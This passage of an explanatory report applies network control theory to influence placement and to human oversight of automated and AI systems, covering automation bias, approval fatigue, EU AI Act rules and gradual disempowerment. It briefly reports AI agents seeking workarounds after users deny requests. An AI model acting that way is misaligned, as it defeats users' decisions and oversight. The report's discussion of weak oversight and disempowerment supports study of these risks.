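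That still tests one model against another. The grid, brain and heating studies all evaluate their computed placements in simulation or by formula. The brain scans are real, but the researchers did not stimulate the regions they selected, and nobody in the grid or heating studies installed a link or a sensor to check the result.

### Distance and overlap matter more than degree

Distant nodes take more energy to control because an effect weakens each time it builds up through another node. Suppose an input enters at one end of a chain of nodes with links of strength one and no decay. A brief push then produces a response of tᵈ/d! at the node d links away after time t. Integrating the square of this response over one unit of time gives that node's diagonal entry in the Gramian. The energy needed to move the node by one unit in that time is at least the inverse of the entry, (2d + 1)(d!)².

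| Links from the input | Energy to move the node by one unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 1 |
| 1 | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least 20 |
| 3 | at least 252 |
| 5 | at least 158,400 |

If m separate chains of the same length lead to the node, the response is m times as large and the bound falls by a factor of m². A hub at the right distance can therefore be an excellent input, because it offers many short routes to nodes that are otherwise hard to reach. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2023), which looks for the best region from which to drive a given brain system, likewise links its results to the number of steps between the region and the system, not necessarily to their physical proximity.

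*Optimal Actuator Design across Ranks and Control Horizons*, whose inputs aren't tied to nodes, finds a similar effect for short deadlines. For systems that a single input can control, the best design with k directions achieves a share of the relaxed optimum that shrinks like T^(2⌈n/k⌉ − 2) as the deadline T approaches zero, where n is the number of states and ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. With ten states, the exponent is 18 for one input, 8 for two and 2 for five, because each input has a shorter chain of states to work through when there are more inputs. Long deadlines weaken this effect, although in a system with strong decay a signal may still fade before it gets far.

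The ranking changes after the first choice because the effects of inputs can overlap. If two hubs have the same neighbours and one already has an input, adding an input at the other increases the log determinant only a little, however many links it has. A remote node with few links may then be the better second choice. It should usually be able to influence other nodes, since an input at a dead end makes only that node easier to move. In a directed network, any node that no other node influences needs its own input, even if it has the fewest links.

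## What is known about placing influence in social and economic networks?

For more than twenty years, computer scientists and economists have studied where to apply influence among people and firms, mostly without the controllability Gramian. Their inputs are free samples, fixed opinions, subsidies or training courses. Diminishing returns hold in only some of their models. Some researchers have tested placements on real people, which none of the grid, brain or heating studies did.

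### Choosing whom to convince first

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) ask which k people a company should persuade to adopt a product so that as many others as possible follow, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. The state records who has adopted, the inputs are the people persuaded at the start (the seeds), and the number of seeds is limited to k. In their independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to convince each neighbour and succeeds with a fixed probability. In their linear threshold model, each person has a random threshold and adopts once the combined weight of their adopting neighbours reaches it.

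The expected number of adopters is submodular in both models. For the cascade, we can toss a coin for every link in advance and keep only the links along which persuasion would succeed. The final adopters are the people whom these links connect to a seed. A new seed adds only people whom the earlier seeds don't reach, so having more earlier seeds never increases the number it adds. This is true for every outcome of the coin tosses, and therefore on average. The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection therefore applies, minus a small error from estimating the average by simulation.

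For example, suppose two popular people can each convince the same ten followers with probability ½, and a third person can convince eight others with the same probability. Seeding one of the popular people produces 6 adopters on average, including the seed. Also seeding the other popular person would add only 3.5 on average, while seeding the third person instead would add 5.

Kempe and colleagues tested greedy selection on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In the threshold model, greedy seeds produced about 18 per cent more adopters than the physicists with the most links, and over 40 per cent more than those closest on average to everyone else. In a cascade where each joint paper gave a 10 per cent chance of persuasion, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Adding more of the physicists with the most links gained almost nothing, and with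 more than 12 seeds, random choices did better than they did. The network was real, but Kempe and colleagues set the probabilities and simulated the adoptions.

Their guarantee for the threshold model also depends on the thresholds being random. Suppose someone gives weight ½ to each of two neighbours and adopts only if both do. Seeding one neighbour has no effect, but seeding the second as well makes the person adopt, so the second adds more than the first. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each neighbour adds ½ to the probability of adoption. For some simple models with known, fixed thresholds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful share of the optimum unless P = NP.

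### Holding a few opinions fixed

In models of opinion averaging, a person who never changes their mind acts as a permanent input. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) considers a network where some of these stubborn agents hold opinion 0 and a planner chooses one more person to hold opinion 1. The state is everyone's opinion, the input is the fixed opinion, and effort is measured by the number of people who must hold it, here one. Everyone else ends up with a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions. In 2013, Yildiz and colleagues studied a version with only two possible opinions.

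The Gramian theorems don't cover this problem, because a stubborn person stops listening to others, which changes A. But the average final opinion still has diminishing returns as more people are fixed at opinion 1. Each person's final opinion is the probability that a random walk starting from them meets a stubborn person with opinion 1 before one with opinion 0. The walk moves from each person to a neighbour with probability equal to the weight that person gives the neighbour's opinion. Adding a stubborn person with opinion 1 helps only on walks that would otherwise have met a 0 first, and the more 1s there are, the fewer such walks remain.

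The best position depends on where the opponents are. Suppose six people stand in a row, each adopts the average of their neighbours' opinions, and the first is an opponent whose opinion is fixed at 0. Fixing the person at the far end at 1 gives the last five people an average opinion of 0.6. Fixing the opponent's neighbour at 1 instead raises that average to 1, because everyone beyond that neighbour is cut off from the opponent.

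*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2018) applies submodular optimisation to Twitter networks with tens of thousands of users, and finds that a few stubborn agents can noticeably shift opinions in its model. People in the model become harder to persuade over time, at different rates, but a planner doesn't need to measure these rates because they don't affect where opinions settle. Another objective in the paper is to maximise the number of people whose opinion exceeds a threshold. This objective can have increasing returns, because one stubborn agent may move someone only part of the way to the threshold and a second may then move them past it.

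Clark, Bushnell and Poovendran (2012), in *A Supermodular Optimization Framework for Leader Selection under Link Noise*, study a similar problem for networked machines such as unmanned vehicles. A few machines, the leaders, hold assigned values, while the rest, the followers, adjust to their neighbours over noisy links. The state consists of the followers' values, the inputs are the leaders, and the cost is the number of leaders. The leaders are chosen to minimise the followers' total mean-square error, ½tr(L⁻¹), where L is the followers' block of the network's weighted Laplacian matrix.

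This formula looks like the average energy tr(W⁻¹), but here adding leaders does have diminishing returns. A follower's error is proportional to the average time a random walk takes to go from the follower to a leader and back. A new leader shortens only the walks that reach it before any other leader, and fewer walks do so when there are more leaders. The error is infinite with no leader, so the 63 per cent guarantee needs a finite starting point, such as one leader already in place.

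Clark and colleagues simulated 100 machines at random positions in a square. To reduce the error to a set level, greedy selection needed 40 leaders, random selection 50, and choosing the machines with the most links over 60. The best-connected machines probably did worst because they clustered in crowded parts of the square. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), by contrast, suggests using high-degree nodes as stubborn agents, but its goal is fast convergence in networks with a few very large hubs.

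### Changing people's incentives

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study a planner who can make an activity, such as studying or investing, more or less rewarding for each person. The state is the list a of everyone's activity levels. The inputs are changes to b, which lists each person's reward per unit of activity regardless of what others do. The sum of the squared changes must stay within a budget.

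Person i's best activity level is bᵢ plus β times the activity of i's neighbours, weighted by the strength of the links. If β is positive, activities are complements and people do more when their neighbours do more. If β is negative, they are substitutes and people do less. As long as these effects are not too strong, there is exactly one state in which everyone responds optimally to everyone else,

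a = (I − βG)⁻¹b,

where G is the matrix of link strengths, which Galeotti and colleagues first assume to be symmetric.

The eigenvectors of G are the network's principal components. Changing incentives along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes activity along the same eigenvector by 1/(1 − βλ) times as much. With complements, this factor is greatest for the largest eigenvalue, and a change along its eigenvector moves everyone's activity in the same direction, with central people moving the most. The factor is greatest for the smallest eigenvalue with substitutes, and a change along that eigenvector tends to move neighbours' activity in opposite directions.

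For example, suppose a middle person is linked to two others, each link has strength 1, and β is 0.5 or −0.5. Everyone's b starts at zero, the budget is 1, and welfare is half the sum of the squared activity levels, as in one of the paper's examples.

| Change for the middle person | Change for each of the others | Welfare with complements | Welfare with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.71 | +0.5 | 5.83 | 0.17 |
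| −0.71 | +0.5 | 0.17 | 5.83 |

With substitutes, encouraging everyone wastes most of the budget, because each person's effort discourages their neighbours. Discouraging the middle person instead leads the other two to do even more. (The model allows negative activity levels, which makes sense for some activities and not for others.)

If people already have their own incentives, the best intervention also depends on those incentives and mixes several components. As the budget grows, the intervention approaches a single component, the top one for complements and the bottom one for substitutes. With complements, getting near the top component takes a larger budget when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, as in a network of two similar communities with few links between them.

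The planner's cost has the same form as Gramian energy. Changing the equilibrium by x costs x′(I − βG)²x, so (I − βG)⁻² takes the place of W in x′W⁻¹x. If people adjust gradually, so that ȧ = −(I − βG)a + b, and everyone can receive an input, the Gramian is ½(I − βG)⁻¹, which has the same eigenvectors in the same order. The order of directions from easiest to hardest is therefore the same under both measures, but the ratios between them differ. In the three-person example, the hardest direction takes 5.8 times as much Gramian energy as the easiest, but 34 times as much of the planner's budget. Gramian energy measures the input needed to reach a state once, whereas the planner pays for a lasting change in incentives that keeps people there.

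The budget in Galeotti and colleagues limits the total change, not the number of people targeted. Adding people to the set of targets can have increasing returns. In the example with complements, adding the second outer person raises the best achievable welfare by 1.25 if the set contains only the first outer person, but by 1.36 if it also contains the middle person. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore doesn't apply to choosing a few people to target.

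### Which banks can steer a lending market?

In *Evolution of controllability in interbank networks*, Delpini and colleagues (2013) look for the driver nodes of a market in which banks lend to each other. The state can be read as each bank's willingness to lend, which depends on the banks that lend to it. An input is a regulator's influence on one bank, and the quantity to minimize is the number of banks the regulator must influence. The drivers are often neither the banks with the most connections nor the largest lenders. The share of banks that are drivers also depends on the time scale at which loans are observed, so daily and monthly data could give a regulator different answers.

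These results are weak guidance for a regulator, because driver counts don't measure how strongly the regulator must push each bank. Cowan and colleagues' objection also applies if each bank's willingness to lend tends to return to a normal level.

*Reverse stress testing interbank networks* takes an approach closer to control energy. The state is the banks' balance sheets, the inputs are outside shocks to them, and the effort is the size of the shocks. The paper uses contagion algorithms to find the least effort that produces a given level of losses. Low effort is undesirable here because it means small shocks can do a lot of damage.

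### What if people respond to being steered?

The main objection to applying control theory to people is that they respond strategically and their behaviour is not linear. The models handle these problems in different ways.

| Model | How people or firms respond | Linear? | 63% guarantee for greedy selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe and colleagues | adopt with a probability that depends on their neighbours | no | yes |
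| stubborn agents | average the opinions around them | yes | yes, for the average opinion |
| Galeotti and colleagues | choose the best response to others | yes | not for choosing whom to target |
| *Evolution of controllability in interbank networks* | follow fixed influences from other banks | yes | not relevant, since it counts drivers |

Strategic behaviour can still be linear, as in Galeotti and colleagues' model, where payoffs are quadratic. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* likewise treats opinion changes as best responses in a game. Nonlinear behaviour can have diminishing returns, as it does in the cascade model. Greater difficulties arise when the same intervention can lead to several outcomes, or when people change their links in response to it.

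*Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (Wang, 2024) addresses the first difficulty. If households want a loan mainly when their neighbours take one, the same intervention may lead to many borrowers or few. The state is each household's decision, the inputs are the households that receive a treatment such as information about the loans, and the cost is the number treated. Wang uses a greedy algorithm to choose households, aiming to maximise welfare in the worst equilibrium. The algorithm's performance guarantee depends on features of the welfare function.

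Wang fitted this model to data from 43 Indian villages and found that households' decisions reinforced each other in 16 of them. For those 16, the fitted model predicts welfare 20 to 270 per cent higher under Wang's choices than under those an aid organisation actually made, but nobody has tried Wang's choices in the villages.

*Network Interventions* (2026) addresses the second difficulty by letting people choose their links. If they already have strong enough reasons to form links, the planner should spend the whole budget on subsidising links rather than people's activity. Subsidising links changes A, so the Gramian theorems don't apply here either. Interventions also change links in real networks, as the title of *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) states.

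In an experiment published in 2013, Carrell, Sacerdote and West used earlier data on how students at the US Air Force Academy affected each other's grades to design groups that would help the weakest students. Those students did worse than similar students in ordinary groups, apparently because weak and strong students kept apart within the new groups.

### Trials in villages

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2018) report the most direct field test of computed seeds in *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* They mapped who learned about farming from whom in 200 villages in Malawi, then had government workers train two farmers per village in pit planting, a method that can raise maize yields in dry areas. The state is which farmers have adopted the method, the inputs are the trained farmers, and the constraint is the number trained. In randomly selected villages,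 the researchers chose the two farmers using simulations on the network map. In others, government extension workers chose them in their usual way, typically by asking village leaders.

Over three years, adoption grew from zero to about 10 per cent overall, and it was about 3 percentage points higher with network-based seeds than with seeds chosen by extension workers. The extension workers' choices are a demanding benchmark because these workers may know who is trusted or eager to try new things, while the simulations used only the network. In 45 per cent of the villages where extension workers chose the seeds, the method had not spread at all after three years.

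The results also suggest that most farmers needed to hear from several people before they adopted. Beaman and colleagues explain this with a model in which farmers weigh what they hear. Suppose each informed contact is right 70 per cent of the time, and a farmer who starts out undecided will adopt only if at least 80 per cent sure that the method is profitable. One favourable report makes the farmer 70 per cent sure and two make the farmer 84 per cent sure, so the farmer adopts only after the second.

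Seeds can then be more valuable together than apart, and greedy selection loses its guarantee. This hardly matters with two seeds, because a computer can simulate all 4,950 possible pairs in a village of 100 farmers. The best pairs share contacts, whereas seeds should be far apart if one report is enough. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) finds a similar pattern in simulations on clustered networks, where neighbouring seeds do better than scattered ones when a single contact rarely leads to adoption, and worse when it often does.

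Mapping a network is expensive, so some programmes instead ask randomly chosen people to name a friend and then target those friends, who tend to have more connections than average. Airoldi and Christakis tested this method in a health education trial in 176 Honduran villages, published in 2024. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports that the villages differed in the share of households targeted, from none to all, and in whether those households were chosen at random or by friend nomination. According to the review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), friend nomination was more efficient than random choice for 34 of 117 outcomes.

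Beaman and colleagues also cite Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, who find that in many models where one contact is enough, adding a few more random seeds works better than choosing seeds carefully. A planner in that situation may not need a network map if an extra seed costs less.

*The illusion of households as entities in social networks* (2025) finds that the best seeds also depend on whether the network's nodes are individuals or households, although both sets of seeds may reach a similar share of the village.

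Recent algorithms still rely mostly on simulated outcomes. *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees* (2026) compares methods for choosing 15 seeds on five datasets, four of which combine real networks with artificial adoption data. Greedy selection for expected spread produced higher simulated welfare than random seeding on all five, with an advantage ranging from 1 per cent to almost sevenfold.

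## When does a human post in an automated process count as an input?

Unlike the trained farmers in Malawi, who could influence their neighbours, a person who checks an automated system's output may have no influence on anything. Banks, courts, hospitals and software firms all have posts of this kind, and an organisation chart shows each as a point of human control. In the linear model, an input matters only through its column b, so if b is close to zero, the input adds almost nothing to the Gramian, whoever holds the post.

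A human-held input is one whose signal a person or a body of people sets. For a reviewer, the natural signal is their own judgement of what should happen, and b is how far that judgement moves the outcome. Suppose a loan officer would refuse a loan, sees that the system recommends approval, and signs anyway. The outcome is the same as if the post were vacant. A post is a real input only if it meets four conditions:

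- The person sees the case in time, with enough information to judge it.
- The person can change the result.
- The person judges independently of the system's recommendation.
- Nothing later in the process undoes the change.

Failing any one of these brings b to zero, because the effects multiply. Suppose a reviewer sees 80 per cent of cases in time, can change 90 per cent of those, keeps to their own judgement in 20 per cent of the cases that remain, and 95 per cent of the resulting changes stand. Only about 14 per cent of the reviewer's judgements then affect an outcome. Averaged over many cases, b shrinks to 0.14 times its nominal size, and the reviewer's Gramian, which contains bb′, shrinks to about 2 per cent. For the strong input b₁ in the first worked example, the gain in log det W would fall from 1.61 to 0.07. Doubling the rate of independent judgement to 40 per cent would quadruple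 the Gramian, while raising the other three rates to 100 per cent would only about double it.

Many posts also differ from inputs in the linear model because they can push the system in only one direction. For example, someone who checks only approved loans can lower the approval rate but can't raise it.

### Seeing the case in time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million actions by customer-built AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, where a human check is probably harder to replace. Anthropic's model Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see later reviews in customers' systems.

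A person can be involved in an automated process without looking closely at what it does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action such as deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the code, so a later code review may not catch it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others did. This may only be because heavy users hear of more incidents, but it gives no sign that awareness makes people careful.

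Sometimes the request for approval leaves out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. For instance, a request to run a short set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Since the sample consists of failures, it can't show how often review prevents them.

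A person can also see a case in time to intervene without approving every step. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring, which is consistent with the figures, although they don't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped. Monitoring also depends on being able to repair mistakes. That is often possible here, since only 0.8 per cent of actions by the customers' agents appeared irreversible.

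### Having the power to change the result

People may rarely use a formal right to override a system if using it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If we measure the signal in effort, extra work per correction means a smaller b.

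Overriding the system can also hurt a reviewer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes authority among its principles for oversight, meaning that overrides should not count against staff whose managers track how many cases they process. An employee who must explain disagreeing with the system, but not agreeing with it, probably has much less influence than one who need explain neither, even though their formal power is the same.

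### Judging independently of the recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it. If a reviewer always follows the recommendation, the system's state determines the signal they send, so their behaviour is part of the dynamics A and adds no free input.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

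| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| very high | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Suppose readers copy the suggestion in a share w of cases and otherwise judge alone. The suggestion affects their accuracy only when they copy it, and then they are correct only if it is. If the two groups of images are equally difficult, the gap therefore equals w. By this estimate, the least experienced radiologists relied on their own judgement in about 40 per cent of cases and the most experienced in about 63 per cent.

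Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than this gap. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped.

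Other experiments find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 overturned a correct judgement. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. But the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among experts who were right and saw wrong advice.

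*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also compares people's readings of X-ray images before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Participants in both studies committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them from being misled.

Automation bias also depends on who is tested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds a rate of 9.0 per cent in the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The survey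 suggests that much of the reported bias comes from participants who have no reason to check carefully. However, the mammogram readers were experts on a familiar task and still followed many wrong suggestions.

Removing the recommendation may not restore independence either, because people can repeat an AI system's mistakes in later cases that they judge without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning makes this less likely. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its 72 doctors ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case. Half the recommendations contained planted errors, and these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. But the case ratings came from three other AI models, so the doctors may have improved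 partly by depending on those models instead.

### Changes that do not last

The experiments on automation bias stop at the reviewer's decision, so they can't show whether a later step reverses it. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, provides some evidence about how influence fades. It found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. The input here was the decision to introduce the tool, and the judges gradually undid much of its effect. In the model, this corresponds to an after-effect e^(Aτ)b that decays quickly, which keeps the Gramian small even if b is large.

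*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents often look for a workaround after a user denies a request, so refusing one action may not determine the outcome.

### Reviewers who changed outcomes

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) recounts that when a technical fault made some scores wrong, the staff overrode many of the errors. They could judge by the report itself as well as the score. Green contrasts such cases with others, such as a trial of live facial recognition in which London police trusted the system's matches far more than its accuracy justified.

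Judges also seem to keep much of their independence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes. The review also cites evidence that automated recommendations lose influence over time. But independence does not guarantee better decisions. Green reports that US judges often override risk assessments in favour of detention. A large b means a person has influence, whether or not they use it well.

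The stage of review also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users can compare a plan with their own goal before the agent does most of the work. Plans are also more open to differences of taste, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that users catch more errors.

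The hotline staff and the users who reject plans both have a basis for judgement other than the system's recommendation, such as a caller's account or the user's own purpose. The studies of experts and students suggest that experience also helps. None of these comparisons randomly assigned people to different kinds of post, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

### Why a low override rate proves little

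A reviewer who rarely overrides a system may be passive or may have little to correct. Suppose two offices each process 10,000 cases. In the first, the system makes 200 errors and the reviewers catch them all. In the second, the system makes 2,000 errors and the reviewers catch 200. If neither office overrides correct recommendations, both have an override rate of 2 per cent.

The rate does not separate b from the signal. When the reviewer agrees with the system, there is no independent signal, so even a post with a large b changes nothing. Measuring b requires cases in which the reviewer should disagree, and an investigator can create them by planting errors. If 100 planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones, the first office will catch all of them and the second about ten.

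Anthropic ran such a test on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

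Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so developers at work may do better. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the stakes were low from the start.

One way to test a single post is to plant errors for the reviewer to catch, and this does not take a thousand trials. If the reviewer misses all 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The errors must resemble real ones, and someone must stop them before they affect a patient or an applicant.

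| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| count overrides | how often the final decision differs from the recommendation | confuses a good system with a passive reviewer |
| plant errors | the share of errors that the reviewer stops | planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| show the advice only after a first judgement | how often the advice changes people's minds | the first judgement may itself reduce automation bias |
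| vary the recommendations at random | how much weight reviewers give them | wrong advice is dangerous in live cases |
| send cases to review at random | the effect of the post on final outcomes | some cases go without review, and rare changes take many cases to detect |

Randomly assigning the review itself is the only one of these designs that tests all four conditions together. The organisation compares the final outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed cases, which will differ little or not at all if the reviewer sees too little, lacks power, copies the system or has their decisions reversed later. Where skipping review would be unsafe, the organisation can instead add a second review at random and measure what it changes.

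### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

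- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

These requirements cover seeing the case and being able to change the result. On independence, the article requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. It sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, and it doesn't require later steps to preserve an override.

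The rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, is stricter. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two miss different errors. If each catches 13.6 per cent of errors, as the coding testers did, two independent reviewers catch 25 per cent, while two who always miss the same errors catch no more than one would alone.

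The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

How regulators will check compliance remains open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but estimating b takes an experiment.

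Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise human discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. The hotline staff show that this conclusion doesn't hold for every post, but Green's proposed remedy doesn't depend on it. He would require an agency to present evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

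## Where would human-held inputs add the most steering capacity?

An institution can keep all its human posts and still become less responsive to people if automation reduces what the people in those posts can do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to society as a whole, arguing that people could gradually lose their influence as AI systems take over more work, without any system suddenly seizing control.

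In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) traces the argument through the economy, culture and politics. AI replaces human labour and then human decisions. It also produces more and more of what people read and watch, and runs an effective bureaucracy with little room for democratic participation. Institutions then slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes very hard to reverse.

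Institutions respond to people partly because they need them. A government depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. In the linear model, the ability to refuse is an input, so replacing a clerk with software removes a column from B.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. It also lists research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues, including finding the point beyond which human influence is critically compromised and measuring how well countermeasures work. The Gramian of the human-held inputs is one narrow candidate for such a measure.

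### Does handing over decisions mean losing influence?

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI, which pursues goals people did not intend, or end with power concentrated among a few people. Even if human labour loses its value, people still own capital, and governments can tax AI systems' earnings. People with money also decide which cultural products sell. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to stay in control. The post guesses that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

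In the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answers a related objection. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race. The co-author is unsure and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

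Jedlička instead objects that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that worsens the losses but none that slows them, and that it leaves out organised opposition. In the model's terms, people who lose influence may create new inputs by striking, voting or passing laws. Jedlička wants to widen the range of plausible futures, so the criticism leaves open whether this opposition would succeed.

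Part of the disagreement comes from treating delegation as a loss of control. The post on the Alignment Forum argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good and might increase people's effective control. The linear model allows for this because the Gramian depends on how far people's signals could move the system, and people can keep that ability without using it. Software that carries out instructions faithfully can also enlarge the Gramian.

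However, people may lose an ability they don't use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a related "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms in 1983, where operators who rarely step in lose the expertise they need when they have to intervene. It also notes that applying this to the oversight of software agents is an analogy nobody has measured.

### The placement problem

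Suppose a benefits agency uses software to assess claims, flag fraud and control spending, and the agency can afford k more human posts. The state x contains quantities such as the approval rate in each office, the backlog and monthly spending. The rows of C pick out the outcomes people care about, such as how many valid claims the agency pays. B contains only human-held inputs. A includes the software's reactions, so it describes the closed-loop dynamics.

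The task is to choose a placement S of k posts that maximises log det(CW(S)C′). An agency that cares only about the total size of people's effects can use the trace instead. Existing human posts are the base inputs. The log determinant is finite only if these existing posts can steer all the outcomes independently or the agency adds a small εI to the matrix.

If the agency adds people and leaves the software alone, A is the same for every placement, so the Gramians of the posts add up. Choosing the posts with the largest individual traces then maximizes the total trace, and greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible improvement in the log determinant. Summers and colleagues note that their results also hold when A changes over time, so the agency can update its software every quarter, provided the updates do not depend on where it places people.

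This condition fails when software learns from people's corrections, because the software's behaviour then depends on which posts exist. It also fails when a person's duties prescribe a fixed response to each situation.

Adding posts may also have increasing returns, even when A is fixed, if the agency wants people to hold the outcomes near a target with little effort instead of moving them to new values. Summers showed this for the regulator cost.

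### When a person replaces the software

An agency often creates a human post by taking a decision away from the software. This changes A as well as B, so the proofs no longer apply. The following example is an original illustration.

Two units follow the discrete-time system x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and neither keeps its own state from one step to the next. Each has a weak human-held base input, so B₀ = I. Unit 1 sends its state to unit 2, where an automated controller cancels it, so A is zero. A person posted at unit 2 would let that state through with weight 1. Posting a person at either unit also adds another input of strength 1 there.

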